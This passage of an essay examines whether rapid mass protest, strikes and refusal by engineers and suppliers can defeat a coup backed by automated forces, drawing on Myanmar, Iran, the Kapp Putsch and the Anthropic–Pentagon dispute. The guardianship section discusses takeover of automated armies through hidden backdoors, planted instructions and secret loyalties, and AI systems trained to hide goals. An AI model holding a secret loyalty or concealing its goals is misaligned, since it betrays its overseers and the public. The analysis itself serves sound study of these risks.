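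The security forces were fairly cautious for the first weeks. From late February they shot protesters in growing numbers, and on 27 March they killed more than 100. The Assistance Association for Political Prisoners, which keeps a list of the dead, had counted more than 700 by mid-April 2021 and more than 7,000 by the end of 2025. Within two months of the largest crowds, protesters in the big cities had gone from mass marches to small groups that gathered for a few minutes and ran.

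The civil servants' strike lasted longer. Public hospitals could treat few patients, banks stayed shut for weeks, and by May the authorities had suspended about 125,000 schoolteachers, more than a quarter of the total. A strike by officials and workers ended the Kapp Putsch in Germany within days in 1920, but Myanmar's generals had soldiers who would act against the strikers. In March soldiers surrounded railway workers' housing in Yangon and evicted the families. Many strikers went back to work after months without pay. The strike did not force the army out, but it left the new government without much of the staff it needed.

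Protesters then took up arms. As Thaler describes, they sought training and weapons from ethnic armed organizations, some of which had fought the state for decades. Elected lawmakers formed a rival government in April 2021, and it declared war on the army that September. In October 2023 an alliance of ethnic forces overran towns and border posts in the northeast. The army introduced conscription in February 2024. In August the alliance captured Lashio, the seat of one of the army's regional commands. By the end of the year the army held most of the big cities but well under half of the country's territory.

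The army lost this ground because it had too few soldiers, even though they mostly obeyed. Its air force, which needs relatively few people, went on bombing towns the infantry had lost, but aircraft could not reopen schools or collect taxes there. In the model's terms, obedience kept *r* low, but the required capacity *R* rose when the army moved from holding a capital to governing a country in revolt. Machines would help a ruler with this shortage, since he could buy them without persuading or conscripting anybody, but they would help less with running the schools.

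Fast resistance was only partly responsible for the army's difficulties. Without the ethnic armies and their mountains, the protesters of 2021 would have had nowhere to train. Thaler wrote in March 2026 that the war seemed to be turning in the military's favor, and that some opposition fighters and supporters might be growing tired of armed struggle. After five years, the resistance had kept the army from securing the country but had not removed it from power, and thousands of people had died.

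### What speed can win without defection

None of these movements failed because people were slow to come out, but some had much longer than others before their opponents drove them from the streets.

| Case | Start to largest crowds | Largest crowds to the end of mass street protest | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 1989 | 32 days | 18 days | Several hundred to several thousand |
| Bahrain 2011 | 8 days | 22 days | 35 by mid-April |
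| Myanmar 2021 | 21 days | About 33 days | More than 700 by mid-April |
| Iran 2025–26 | 11 days | 6 days | At least 4,200 |

The date when mass protest ended in Myanmar is approximate, and the table uses the day of the worst shooting. Four cases can't establish a rule, but the movement with the longest interval before suppression gained the most, and the one with the shortest gained very little. Much of that interval came from rulers hesitating or waiting for reinforcements. Machines already in place would remove the wait for reinforcements, though a ruler might still hesitate before ordering them to fire.

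People can use such an interval for things that don't depend on soldiers changing their minds, such as completing a lawful act. Lawmakers in Seoul managed to vote in time with help from troops who stalled. Myanmar's generals prevented a similar attempt by seizing power before parliament met. Elected members responded by forming a committee on 5 February that claimed to speak for the legislature. No soldier obeyed it, but a vote or a court ruling can also matter to people outside the military, such as a foreign central banker deciding whose signature is valid.

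On 4 February, three days after the coup, Myanmar's new rulers tried to withdraw about $1 billion that the country's central bank held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The bank blocked the transfer, and an order from President Biden later gave the US government the legal power to hold the money indefinitely. The loyalty of Myanmar's soldiers did not affect the outcome, but speed was decisive, because the money would have been gone if American officials had needed a month to decide whether a coup had taken place.

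Fast resistance also helped keep the generals from taking Myanmar's seat at the United Nations. On 26 February the country's ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, condemned the coup in the General Assembly and raised three fingers in the protesters' salute. The army dismissed him, but the UN put off deciding between the rival claims and he kept the seat for years, partly because there was still a body of elected lawmakers for him to represent. This did not stop any air strikes, but it denied the generals a platform and made it harder for them to present their rule as settled.

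Sanctions are less dependable. The United States put sanctions on Myanmar's leading generals within two weeks of the coup and on the army's two big holding companies in March 2021, but both companies kept operating. Western governments stopped selling arms to China after June 1989, and the European embargo is still in force, but most of the economic measures lapsed within a few years. Iran was already under such heavy sanctions that other countries had little left to withdraw. Thaler adds that the United States and other countries have become less willing or able to hold violent governments to account, so a movement that mobilizes quickly to win foreign pressure may now get less of it.

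Fast resistance can also force a ruler to use violence where people can see it. Foreign television crews were in Beijing in May 1989 to cover the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's visit, and many were still there in June. Iranians posted hundreds of videos in the days before the blackout of 8 January. Two weeks after the shooting, the UN Human Rights Council extended its investigation of Iran by two years, according to Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN Human Rights Council Extends Iran Fact-Finding Mission* (2026). The investigators interviewed 73 people and studied videos, satellite images and medical records. Their report, published that September, found that the authorities had committed crimes against humanity, including murder and torture, according to the summary in Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN* (2026).

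Such findings may eventually help convict someone, but they have done little for the prisoners. In January the White House said that Iran had halted 800 executions after President Trump threatened to act, but Iran never confirmed that number. Executions linked to the protests began in March, and by early October Iran had executed at least 33 of the people it had arrested, according to Shafaq News' *CHRI* (2026). If the threat had any effect on these cases, it delayed the executions by about two months.

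Finally, delay lets people get away. After June 1989 a network based in Hong Kong smuggled several hundred Chinese dissidents out of the country, and after the 2021 coup in Myanmar many lawmakers reached the borderlands or neighboring states. Records are easier to save, since a hospital's casualty list or a ministry's archive can be copied in minutes if the internet is still up. Automation threatens escape in particular. An official at a checkpoint may let through a wanted doctor he recognizes, but an automated gate that checks every face against a list will not. People who expect automated borders would have to leave in the first hours, when few of them know they need to.

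### Whether killings by machines would backfire

Brian Martin, who criticized Sharp's theory of power in 1989, concludes in *Killer robots and deepfakes* (2023) that armed robots probably wouldn't change the dynamics of nonviolent action very much. He sees no obvious way to use weapons against strikes and boycotts, so robots would matter mostly at public protests, where police already carry guns and sometimes fire them.

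Martin's example is Sharpeville, where South African police shot perhaps a hundred protesters in 1960. The police tried to hide that they had shot many of them in the back and had used banned bullets, but journalists were there and the story was reported worldwide. Martin argues that if robots had done the shooting, outrage would still have depended on credible reports of what happened, and leaders would have tried to escape the blame, as they do now. He also cites survey research in which people held the makers and users of autonomous weapons responsible for what the weapons did. With robots, a ruler might even find it harder to blame a massacre on one frightened policeman.

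Martin concludes that protesters should treat robots much as they would treat human police. Although a robot has no feelings, people who see protesters smash one could take it as aggression and come to accept a harsher response. He also suggests trying to win the robots over, on the assumption that engineers would program them to respond to what protesters do. Friendliness could make a crowd-control robot with cautious rules less aggressive, but it would not affect a machine whose owner has ordered it to clear the square.

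Martin's argument is strongest where police would have fired anyway. At Sharpeville the police obeyed, so replacing them with machines would not have left the protesters worse off. The argument does not cover Belgrade in 2000, where the police pretended not to hear the order to fire. Machines might have carried out a massacre there, and the protesters would then have needed public outrage to achieve what police inaction achieved without it.

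Strikes are also less safe from enforcement than he suggests. Myanmar's soldiers could not make railway workers drive trains, but they could find out where the workers lived and evict their families. Software is already good at finding strikers.

Backfire also requires that some of the people who learn of the violence and think it unjust withdraw something the ruler needs. Soldiers have often been the most important of these people. If machines do the enforcing, soldiers may be just as shocked, but the ruler can ignore them. The pressure would have to come from others who learn of the violence.

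Nennstiel lists five movements that won at least some of their aims without significant disobedience in the security forces: Thailand in 1973 and 1992, South Korea in 1987, the Central African Republic in 1993 and Nepal in 2006. In May 1992, Thai soldiers fired on crowds in Bangkok for several nights, and the prime minister resigned within a week after the king publicly rebuked him. South Korea's government conceded direct presidential elections in June 1987 after less than three weeks of nationwide protest. It was due to host the Olympic Games the next year, and its American ally had warned it against using the army. Some of these classifications are open to dispute. In 1973, for example, the Thai army's commander declined to keep backing the government. Still, a government that depends on a king or a foreign protector can fall even if its soldiers obey.

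The rulers who survived faced less pressure from their audiences. Saudi Arabia, Bahrain's most important ally, sent troops to help with the repression, and the United States, which bases a fleet in Bahrain, delayed an arms sale but did not break with the government. China's leaders needed foreign trade, but foreign companies also wanted to trade with China. Sharpeville is weaker evidence for backfire than its fame suggests, because the South African government responded by declaring a state of emergency and banning the main African opposition parties, and apartheid lasted another three decades.

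In Iran, the audience most able to hurt the government was already hostile. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in late February killed senior leaders, but the Wall Street Journal reports that it also helped the government claim to be fighting foreign intervention and strengthened its support among some Iranians. Foreign bombing can undo the effect of a massacre on public opinion at home.

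A government can also hide the violence from the people who would be outraged. Many Iranians who went out on 9 January did not know how many had died the night before. The shutdown lasted nearly five months, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran, and pro-government accounts and AI fakes filled the gap, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks, quoted in the British bulletin. Martin warns, in the second half of his article, that people who get used to deepfakes may dismiss genuine footage. This is a problem for his view of robots, because he considers publicity the key to outrage. The ruler would also own the recordings that police robots made of everything they did.

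Backfire would therefore survive automation in some countries but not in others. A ruler who depends on tourism, exports or a foreign alliance would still have to consider how people would react to a massacre, whether soldiers or machines carried it out. A ruler with oil and a permissive patron could already ignore most people's reactions, but not his own soldiers' horror, and automation would remove that constraint.

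### What speed costs

Acting fast adds to the danger when the forces obey. A crowd that gathers faster than news travels may walk into gunfire that a slower crowd would have heard about. Acting early also shows the police who is willing to protest. In Iran, HRANA had counted 42,324 arrests by late January, and security forces searched hospitals for the wounded. State-linked media reported the arrest of 33 people who had issued calls to protest on Instagram and Telegram on 6 January, two days before the peak. Nennstiel warns that trying to befriend soldiers who are very unlikely to disobey puts people at risk for nothing and leaves a movement demoralized. But protesters can rarely tell on the first day whether soldiers will obey, so a fast movement has to take that risk without knowing.

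Movements that form in a few days often have no leaders who could call off protests or negotiate with the government. Thaler sees an advantage in this, because the police cannot end such a movement by arresting its leaders. But its members may agree only on what they oppose, and then a better organized group, such as the army, can take power once they have weakened the government. After Chile's protests of 2019 and 2020, a former student leader became president, but voters rejected two drafts of a new constitution and then elected a far-right president.

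The SAIS Observer argues that Iran's opposition also lacked a public plan for soldiers who wanted to leave. During the 1979 revolution, Ayatollah Khomeini told protesters to offer soldiers a way out and not to confront them, and revolutionaries built networks to look after deserters and their families. That work takes months and has to start before the first march. Helping deserters would be of little use against machines, but other slow work, such as building a strike fund, would still be useful. Myanmar's civil servants could stop work within two days because they needed nobody's permission, but staying out for a year took money that most of them did not have.

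A fast movement that meets lethal force may turn to weapons before it has weighed the consequences. Nennstiel describes how civilians under fire ask deserters to protect them, which can shift a movement towards war, as happened in Libya and Syria after 2011. Onken and colleagues point out that governments have been widening their lead in weaponry since the machine gun, so armed challengers face worse odds than they did in the nineteenth century. Autonomous weapons would presumably widen that lead further. If soldiers no longer refuse orders, protesters may feel they have nothing to lose by fighting, even though fighting has become much harder to win. Myanmar's resistance did better than we would expect from this reasoning, but the army it faced was running out of men.

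## Operators, engineers and suppliers behind automated forces

Myanmar's air force needed fewer people than its infantry but still needed some, and so would a force of drones and robots. People have to send the machines out, supervise them, charge their batteries, repair them, update their software and build their replacements. These people rarely face a crowd, but many can lawfully refuse a task, resign or stop work. If enough of them did, a ruler would lose the use of the machines, much as earlier rulers lost soldiers.

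### Who the machines still need

Automated forces accept orders only from people with the right passwords, cryptographic keys or software permissions. A national system might have a few dozen such commanders. A commander who refuses an order immediately stops the forces he controls, as Kwak Jong-geun did when he kept his troops out of the National Assembly chamber in Seoul. But a ruler can replace a commander within minutes if someone loyal can reassign the permissions. That person may be a mid-ranking administrator who is unknown outside the organization.

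Operators are more numerous. Beginners can learn to fly a small autonomous drone in about a day or less, so only the pilots of large aircraft are hard to replace.

If the people who swap batteries and load ammunition refuse to work, machines start dropping out the same day. A small battery-powered drone flies for perhaps half an hour, and the Ukrainian robot that held a position for 45 days had to come in every 48 hours. But these workers are easy to replace, since anyone can learn to swap a battery in an afternoon. Aircraft mechanics are harder to replace because they take years to train, though their absence takes longer to show.

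Afghanistan in 2021 gives some idea of how long a force can keep its equipment working without outside support. Its air force relied on foreign contractors for maintenance, and in January American advisers warned that without them no type of aircraft would stay fit for combat for more than a few months. The contractors left along with US troops. The US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction reported that the share of Black Hawk helicopters ready to fly fell from 77% in May to 39% in June. The contractors' departure explains only part of the fall, because crews were also flying far more than maintenance schedules allowed as the Taliban advanced.

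Software engineers fix faults and adapt systems to new conditions. In Ukraine, they have to do this constantly because each side keeps changing its jamming. A ruler facing unarmed citizens wouldn't have to keep up with an opponent's jamming, so he could probably run old software for months.

AI developers build the models that analyze intercepted messages, recognize faces or plan operations. Their power to refuse depends on where a model runs. If the ruler's officials use it through the developer's servers, the developer can cut off their access immediately. If the officials have a copy on their own computers, the developer can only withhold later versions. This distinction came up in the Pentagon's dispute with the American AI company Anthropic. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could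 manipulate the government version of its model after delivery.

Cloud companies rent out the computers on which such software runs. A large data center may employ only a few dozen people on a shift, but managers can usually cut off a customer remotely without their help. The makers of chips, motors and cameras are mostly abroad. The United States stopped supplying parts for Iran's F-14 fighters after the 1979 revolution, but Iran still had some flying four decades later, partly because it stripped others for parts. Smuggling also weakens supply cutoffs. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone contained a computing module from the American company Nvidia, although the United States had banned such exports in 2022.

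The table compares these groups for a medium-sized country. The entries are rough judgments, and some would change a lot depending on the country's equipment.

| Group | Number | Time to replace | Public reachability | Delay before refusal has effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders with access | A few dozen | Minutes to days | Low, mostly through colleagues, family and broadcasts | None |
| Operators of small drones | Hundreds to thousands | About a day | High if they work near the crowd | None |
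| Pilots of large drones | Hundreds | Months to years | Low, on closed bases | Hours |
| Battery and loading crews | Hundreds to thousands | Hours | Moderate, at depots | Under an hour to two days |
| Mechanics | Thousands | Months to years | Moderate, at depots and through unions | Weeks to months |
| Software engineers | Tens to hundreds per system | Months | High, online and at offices | Weeks to months |
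| AI developers | Thousands, in a few companies | Months | High, though often abroad | None if the model runs on their servers, otherwise months |
| Cloud and data-center staff | Dozens to hundreds per site | Days to months | Moderate, through their companies | Minutes once managers decide |
| Foreign chip and parts makers | Dozens of firms | Weeks through smugglers, years for a domestic industry | Moderate, through their governments | Months to years |

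The people whose refusal takes effect fastest tend to be the easiest to replace, while refusal by those who are hardest to replace often has little effect at first. A soldier's work cannot be stored, so when he stops, the ruler loses it immediately. By the time a drone or AI model is delivered, its makers have already done their work, so they can withhold only the next one. A ruler who expects trouble can also stockpile batteries and spare parts.

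### Whom a fast mobilization could reach in time

Consolidation may take hours or days, while a mechanics' refusal may take weeks to matter. In the extended model, a ruler with 60% automation and fully obedient soldiers would last about eleven weeks if machines dropped out at the Afghan rate of about half each month. If 90% of his soldiers also refused, he would last twelve days. In Iran, mass protest ended 17 days after the first shop closures, so a mechanics' strike alone would have taken effect too late. Myanmar's protesters kept up mass marches for nearly eight weeks, long enough for missed maintenance to strain a force if other people also refuse.

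A movement with only a night to act should therefore concentrate on the operators of the ruler's systems, the commanders with access to them and the managers of the companies that host them. Operators who work beside the police can see and hear the crowd. Commanders may be out of the crowd's sight, but people can still reach them through their families, former classmates and television. An appeal from a speaker of parliament or a retired general could reach them within minutes, and they need to hold off for only a few hours.

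Companies abroad can refuse a ruler more safely than local staff can, because he can't arrest their managers. The New York Federal Reserve blocked a withdrawal by Myanmar within days of the 2021 coup. A cloud company could act just as quickly, but it would first have to decide who the lawful government was, and it could act only if the ruler's software ran on its machines. Governments that worry about being cut off will keep their most sensitive systems at home, where a ruler can order a company to go on serving him and threaten its staff with prison.

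People also need to know what they are refusing. A policeman at a barricade can see what his order means, but a programmer may not know who uses his code. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that companies are poorly placed to police government uses, partly because contracts often require them to keep no data. It says Anthropic's model Claude was reportedly involved in the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in choosing targets during the fighting with Iran. An engineer who learns from a newspaper how a government used his work has learned too late for his refusal to change the result.

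Engineers could help most quickly by acting on decisions they had already made. If a company had committed in writing to suspend service when somebody dissolves parliament by force, its managers could do so that evening instead of debating for several weeks. The commitment would still depend on the people responsible for carrying it out.

### The guardianship dilemma

Rulers have faced a version of this dependence for as long as they have had armies. A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. A weak army may fail to stop an invasion or a revolt, but the generals of a strong one may seize power themselves.

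McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that this logic is incomplete because a general who takes over also inherits the ruler's enemies. In their model, a force with competence θ and resources *m* defeats an opponent with resources *n* with probability

θ*m* / (θ*m* + *n*)

The general gets a benefit *b* from the existing order if he stays loyal and the state survives. If he stages a coup at a cost *c*, and then survives the threat himself, he gets the full benefit of ruling, which equals 1. Let *w* be his chance of defeating the ruler's guards and *s* his chance of defeating the outside threat. Loyalty is worth *sb* to him and a coup is worth *sw* − *c*, so he stages one when

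*s*(*w* − *b*) > *c*

Suppose he is as competent as the ruler and has four times the guards' resources, so *w* is 0.8. Let *b* be 0.4 and *c* be 0.2. If the outside threat is as strong as the guards, *s* is also 0.8 and the left side is 0.32, so he attempts a coup. If the threat is six times as strong as the guards, *s* falls to 0.4 and the left side to 0.16, so he stays loyal. He switches from a coup to loyalty when the threat is four times as strong as the guards.

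A serious threat thus makes the army safer for the ruler, as long as he knows how serious it is. The dilemma returns when the army knows more about the threat than he does. A ruler who thinks the threat is six times as strong as his guards might build this army. If the threat is only as strong as the guards, he has given a general the means and the motive to overthrow him.

Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that an army can betray a ruler by declining to defend him against an uprising. Competent armies often survive a change of government intact, so they have little reason to fight for the old one. In Paine's theory, they stay loyal only if the opposition threatens the whole elite.

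Automation can protect a ruler from his generals, since a general whose soldiers are machines commands them only as long as their software accepts his orders. The power to remove the ruler then moves to whoever controls the software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several ways to take over an automated army, including political subversion, hidden backdoors and instructions planted by insiders. It names enemy states, people at the companies that build the army and politicians in office as possible culprits.

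The new guardians may be more dangerous to the ruler than the old ones. If the same software runs his army and his personal guards, whoever controls it can turn both against him, and *w* rises from 0.8 to nearly 1. In the example, this person would then attempt a coup when facing any threat up to eight times as strong as the guards would have been, twice the previous limit. The plot is also less likely to leak, because the person controlling the software doesn't need to persuade other officers. The people who run the sensors may also know more about the threat than the ruler does, and McMahon and Slantchev find that the dilemma returns under that condition. Paine's reasoning applies to suppliers too, because a cloud company that expects to serve the next government has little reason to defend this one.

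Forethought is particularly concerned about secret loyalties, hidden instructions that make an AI system serve someone other than its apparent owner. Researchers have already trained AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them. In April 2025, Forethought thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed, because the work would take many skilled people. As long as that is true, ordinary engineers protect both the ruler and the public, since any of them might notice the attempt and report it.

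*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. It argues that machines can only simulate loyalty, that autonomous systems may act against the government that deploys them, and that automation will leave the state with many redundant and resentful citizens. The first two points depend on engineers failing to make machines reliably obedient. If the machines did obey, the resentful citizens would matter less than they used to. Protesters also could not call on an uncontrollable army for help.

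### How a ruler might divide control

A ruler can divide control so that no single person can command the force, but this gives more people the power to refuse. Suppose five people hold keys and decide independently. In a crisis, each has a 20% chance of refusing a lawless order and a 5% chance of being ready to turn the machines on the ruler. The outcome then depends on how many keys an order needs.

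| Keys needed for an order | Chance that refusals block it | Chance that disloyal holders could command the force |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 0.03% | 22.6% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| All five | 67.2% | Almost zero |

These figures are invented, but they suggest that a well-designed system would make the dilemma much less severe. If the system requires three of five keys, the ruler runs little risk from either side. An army's command structure is much harder to design this precisely, because officers can agree among themselves to ignore it.

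Speed could still matter if appeals from colleagues and the sight of a large crowd make key holders more likely to refuse. By the same calculation, if each holder's chance of refusing rises from 20% to 60%, the chance that refusals block a three-key order rises from about 6% to 68%. No other group in an automated force is as small and has as immediate an effect. But the ruler picks the five holders, keeps their names secret and can replace them as long as the system lets him do so without their agreement.

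### When technology workers have refused

Whether technicians would refuse is partly an empirical question. The best-known case suggests that some would, although Roger Berkowitz feared that programmers would find it easier than soldiers to justify their work to themselves. In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. After employees found out early the next year, more than 3,000 signed a letter, made public in April 2018, asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

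The software that the Google employees objected to analyzed video and did not fire weapons. Google decided not to renew the contract about eight weeks after their public letter, and nothing forced them to act faster. But their success changed Google more than the Pentagon. The existing contract ran until March 2019, other companies took over the work, and Maven grew into one of the US military's main AI systems. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons.

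Employers have since become less patient with staff protests. In April 2024 Google staff held sit-ins in New York and California against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and about 20 more within a week, and kept the contract. The dismissals showed other employees that they could lose their jobs for protesting at work, even in a democracy and over a legal contract.

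In 2025 Microsoft also dismissed several employees who had protested against its work for Israel's military. That August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Seven weeks later Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services. The newspaper report seems to have been the immediate cause, though the protests had kept attention on the subject inside the company. By then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere. A company can withdraw a service in minutes, but the customer may already have left by the time managers decide to do it.

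In July 2026 an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" addressed the speed of AI development. An open letter doesn't withdraw labor, so a government that depended on the signatories would have lost nothing the day it appeared. But a public list of names can show engineers that they are not alone, which is part of what a general's refusal on live television does for officers. The list doesn't show how many of them would stop work if doing so meant losing their jobs.

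Forethought's post on government use of AI proposes building on this kind of organizing with a coalition of AI company employees who would agree on uses they will not support and enforce these limits with boycotts. Members would make individual pledges, partly to avoid trouble with competition law. Forethought thinks their high salaries show that they have bargaining power. The proposed coalition is modeled on the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945. The federation supported the law that put atomic energy under civilian control the next year. Those scientists influenced a law that took months to pass, and did not have to stop anything overnight.

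### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The largest recent refusal by an AI developer came from a company and its chief executive rather than organized staff. According to Anthropic's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the US Department of Defense began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 the department demanded that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

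The dispute became public in February 2026, when President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 4 March Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The label bars military contractors from using the company's products in their work for the Defense Department. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not back down, and the company sued in two courts.

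The two courts reached opposite results. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under one law, finding that it was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in the Washington case is broader. It covers manipulation by "any person", while the law in the California case is about sabotage by an "adversary", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

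The appeals court accepted that Anthropic may have had noble intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court relied on the fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that the court thought it enough that Anthropic could in theory send updates, and that the court cited tasks Claude had supposedly refused, although Anthropic had later resolved those cases.

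Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 18 November the administration urged the full court to refuse, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

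By refusing, Anthropic has so far kept its two limits in place but lost its military business. The refusal has not stopped the Pentagon from using AI for either purpose. The department had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other AI developers in July 2025, so it had other suppliers to turn to. It also gave itself until 30 September 2026, almost seven months after the designation, to end all work involving Anthropic. That probably overestimates how long it takes to replace an AI supplier, since a ruler in a hurry would accept a worse substitute sooner.

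The dispute was over contract terms, not a seizure of power, and it took place while courts were open and judges were ruling against the government. If a new ruler had closed the courts, a company could lose within hours what Anthropic has spent most of a year defending, but its managers and staff would have a much clearer reason to refuse. The Washington ruling also gives the government a way to punish suppliers that train their models to refuse certain tasks, which matters for any rule that relies on such models.

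### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

Workers who are hard to replace can still lose a strike. On 3 August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers walked out over pay and hours. Few other people could do their jobs, and an untrained replacement could cause a crash. Federal law prohibits strikes by government employees, and President Ronald Reagan gave the controllers 48 hours to return. Two days later he dismissed the more than 11,000 who had not returned.

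The aviation authority had prepared for a strike. It put about 3,000 supervisors to work alongside 2,000 controllers who had stayed and 900 military controllers, and it reduced traffic at the busiest airports. These 5,900 people were less than half the number who had walked out, but at least half of normal flights operated in the first days and roughly three-quarters soon afterwards. Rebuilding the workforce took about ten years.

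A ruler who loses specialists cares more about how soon he can manage without them than about how long it takes to replace them. Training new air traffic controllers took years, but the government could manage without the old ones within days because it could accept fewer flights. Likewise, a ruler who has lost half of his drone mechanics doesn't need to replace them if half of his drones are enough to keep a frightened city quiet.

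The controllers also struck alone, while airline pilots kept flying. If the pilots had refused, supervisors could not have kept the planes in the air. Technicians who stop work during a seizure of power would need support from people in neighboring jobs, such as the operators who could fly an unserviced drone or ground it as unsafe. The public might be more sympathetic to them than to the controllers. Most Americans supported Reagan, who was enforcing an existing law against a strike for better pay, whereas engineers who refuse to serve an illegal government can say that they are the ones obeying the law. That argument won't protect them from dismissal or arrest, though.

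### Whether AI could do these jobs too

Forethought argues, however, that AI could eventually replace technicians as well as soldiers. An AI company's leaders might have AI systems do the engineering, and those systems would not sign letters or resign. Operators would also lose their role once the machines could run without them. For physical work, Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour once manufacturers scale up production. If robots could do a mechanic's job at that price, a ruler would have no financial reason to employ people he distrusts.

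This reply is stronger for some workers than for others. Software work is the closest to automation in 2026, so the engineers who have organized most visibly may also lose their bargaining power first. Repairing a damaged aircraft or running a chip factory is much harder to automate. A ruler might therefore be able to replace his programmers years before his mechanics or foreign suppliers.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) casts doubt on military automation as a whole, arguing that commercial AI succeeds where institutions provide favorable conditions, which war often lacks. Ukraine's robots have since made some of the older skepticism outdated, though people still do a great deal of work to keep them useful. Policing a city at home is also more orderly than fighting a war, because the state already has the maps, identity records and phone networks. A coup may disrupt that order,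 particularly if the officials who keep the records stop work.

A ruler who replaced his engineers with AI would also have trouble knowing whether the system still obeyed him. Few rulers can read code, so he would have to trust an expert or another AI system that somebody had built. If Forethought is right that automated development makes it easier to insert secret loyalties, he would be removing the people most likely to warn him about them. The guardianship dilemma gives him a selfish reason to keep some independent engineers, who can refuse his orders.

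A leader planning to seize power would also need to finish replacing people first, since he could not easily do it in the middle of a crisis. Until then, the technicians training their replacements would still have some power to object and months in which to use it. A strike during those months would hurt the government far more than one held after the handover, but it would be harder to organize because nobody would yet have done anything illegal.

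## Officials, workers and the economy

A ruler whose soldiers or machines control every street still has to pay his staff, collect taxes, and keep the electricity, food supply and trains running. Millions of people do that work, and hardly any of them receive orders to use force. An official who refuses to sign a decree or release a payment blocks that order. Strikers usually don't block a specific order, but they make governing harder each day until the ruler gives way or the strikers run out of money. In Germany in March 1920, officials refused orders while workers went on strike, even though the troops they faced were willing to shoot.

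### The Kapp Putsch, day by day

The Treaty of Versailles obliged Germany to cut its army to 100,000 men, so the government began to dissolve the Freikorps, volunteer units made up largely of former soldiers. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, would not accept this. He joined forces with Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official from East Prussia, and on the night of 12 March he sent the 5,000 men of the Ehrhardt Brigade, one of the units due to be dissolved, to take the capital. The government had some warning and issued arrest warrants, which scared Waldemar Pabst, the man who was supposed to organize the coup, into leaving Berlin, according to Conrad (2020), in *Vor 100 Jahren probten Rechtsextremisten den Staatsstreich in Berlin*.

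Before dawn on 13 March 1920, Defense Minister Gustav Noske asked his generals to stop the brigade. All but one advised against it, and General Hans von Seeckt told him that the German army does not shoot at the German army. The best account of the next few hours is *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (Brecht 1966), the recollections of a Chancellery official. As President Friedrich Ebert and most ministers left for Dresden, their press chief handed Brecht a call for a general strike, which he passed to the newspapers. Brecht then phoned his brother, who said he would fill his bathtub because strikes tended to cut off the water.

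Brecht remembered how bare the first decrees of the 1918 revolution had looked without an official stamp. He had all the Chancellery's metal stamps brought to him and put them in his overcoat. Kapp arrived at seven. Later a man came in with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked Brecht to work for the new chancellor. Brecht answered that he had sworn an oath to the constitution, and left with the stamps. On the street he passed people hurrying to work who did not know anything had happened.

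That afternoon the largest union federation and its white-collar ally backed the strike, according to *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920* (Schneider, 2021). The strike began in Berlin on Sunday. The Communists joined that day, after at first refusing to help a government they despised. Conrad says the civil servants' federations joined that day too, while Schneider dates their call to Tuesday. Many members had stopped work before their organizations told them to, so the difference in dates matters less than it seems.

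On Monday 15 March the strike spread across the country, and 12 million people took part. Trains, trams, post and telephone services stopped, and factories and government offices closed. Berlin lost electricity, gas and water, according to the archive German History in Documents and Images. Army units in the city could communicate only by courier.

The plotters also could not get money, because the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, refused to pay the rebel soldiers' wages. In an often-told story, Kapp ordered Hermann Ehrhardt to take the cash by force, and Ehrhardt replied that he was an officer, not a bank robber. Whether or not he said it, 5,000 armed men could have emptied a vault, so the refusal held partly because nobody was prepared to override it. A robbery would have paid the troops for a while, but it would not have given Kapp a working central bank.

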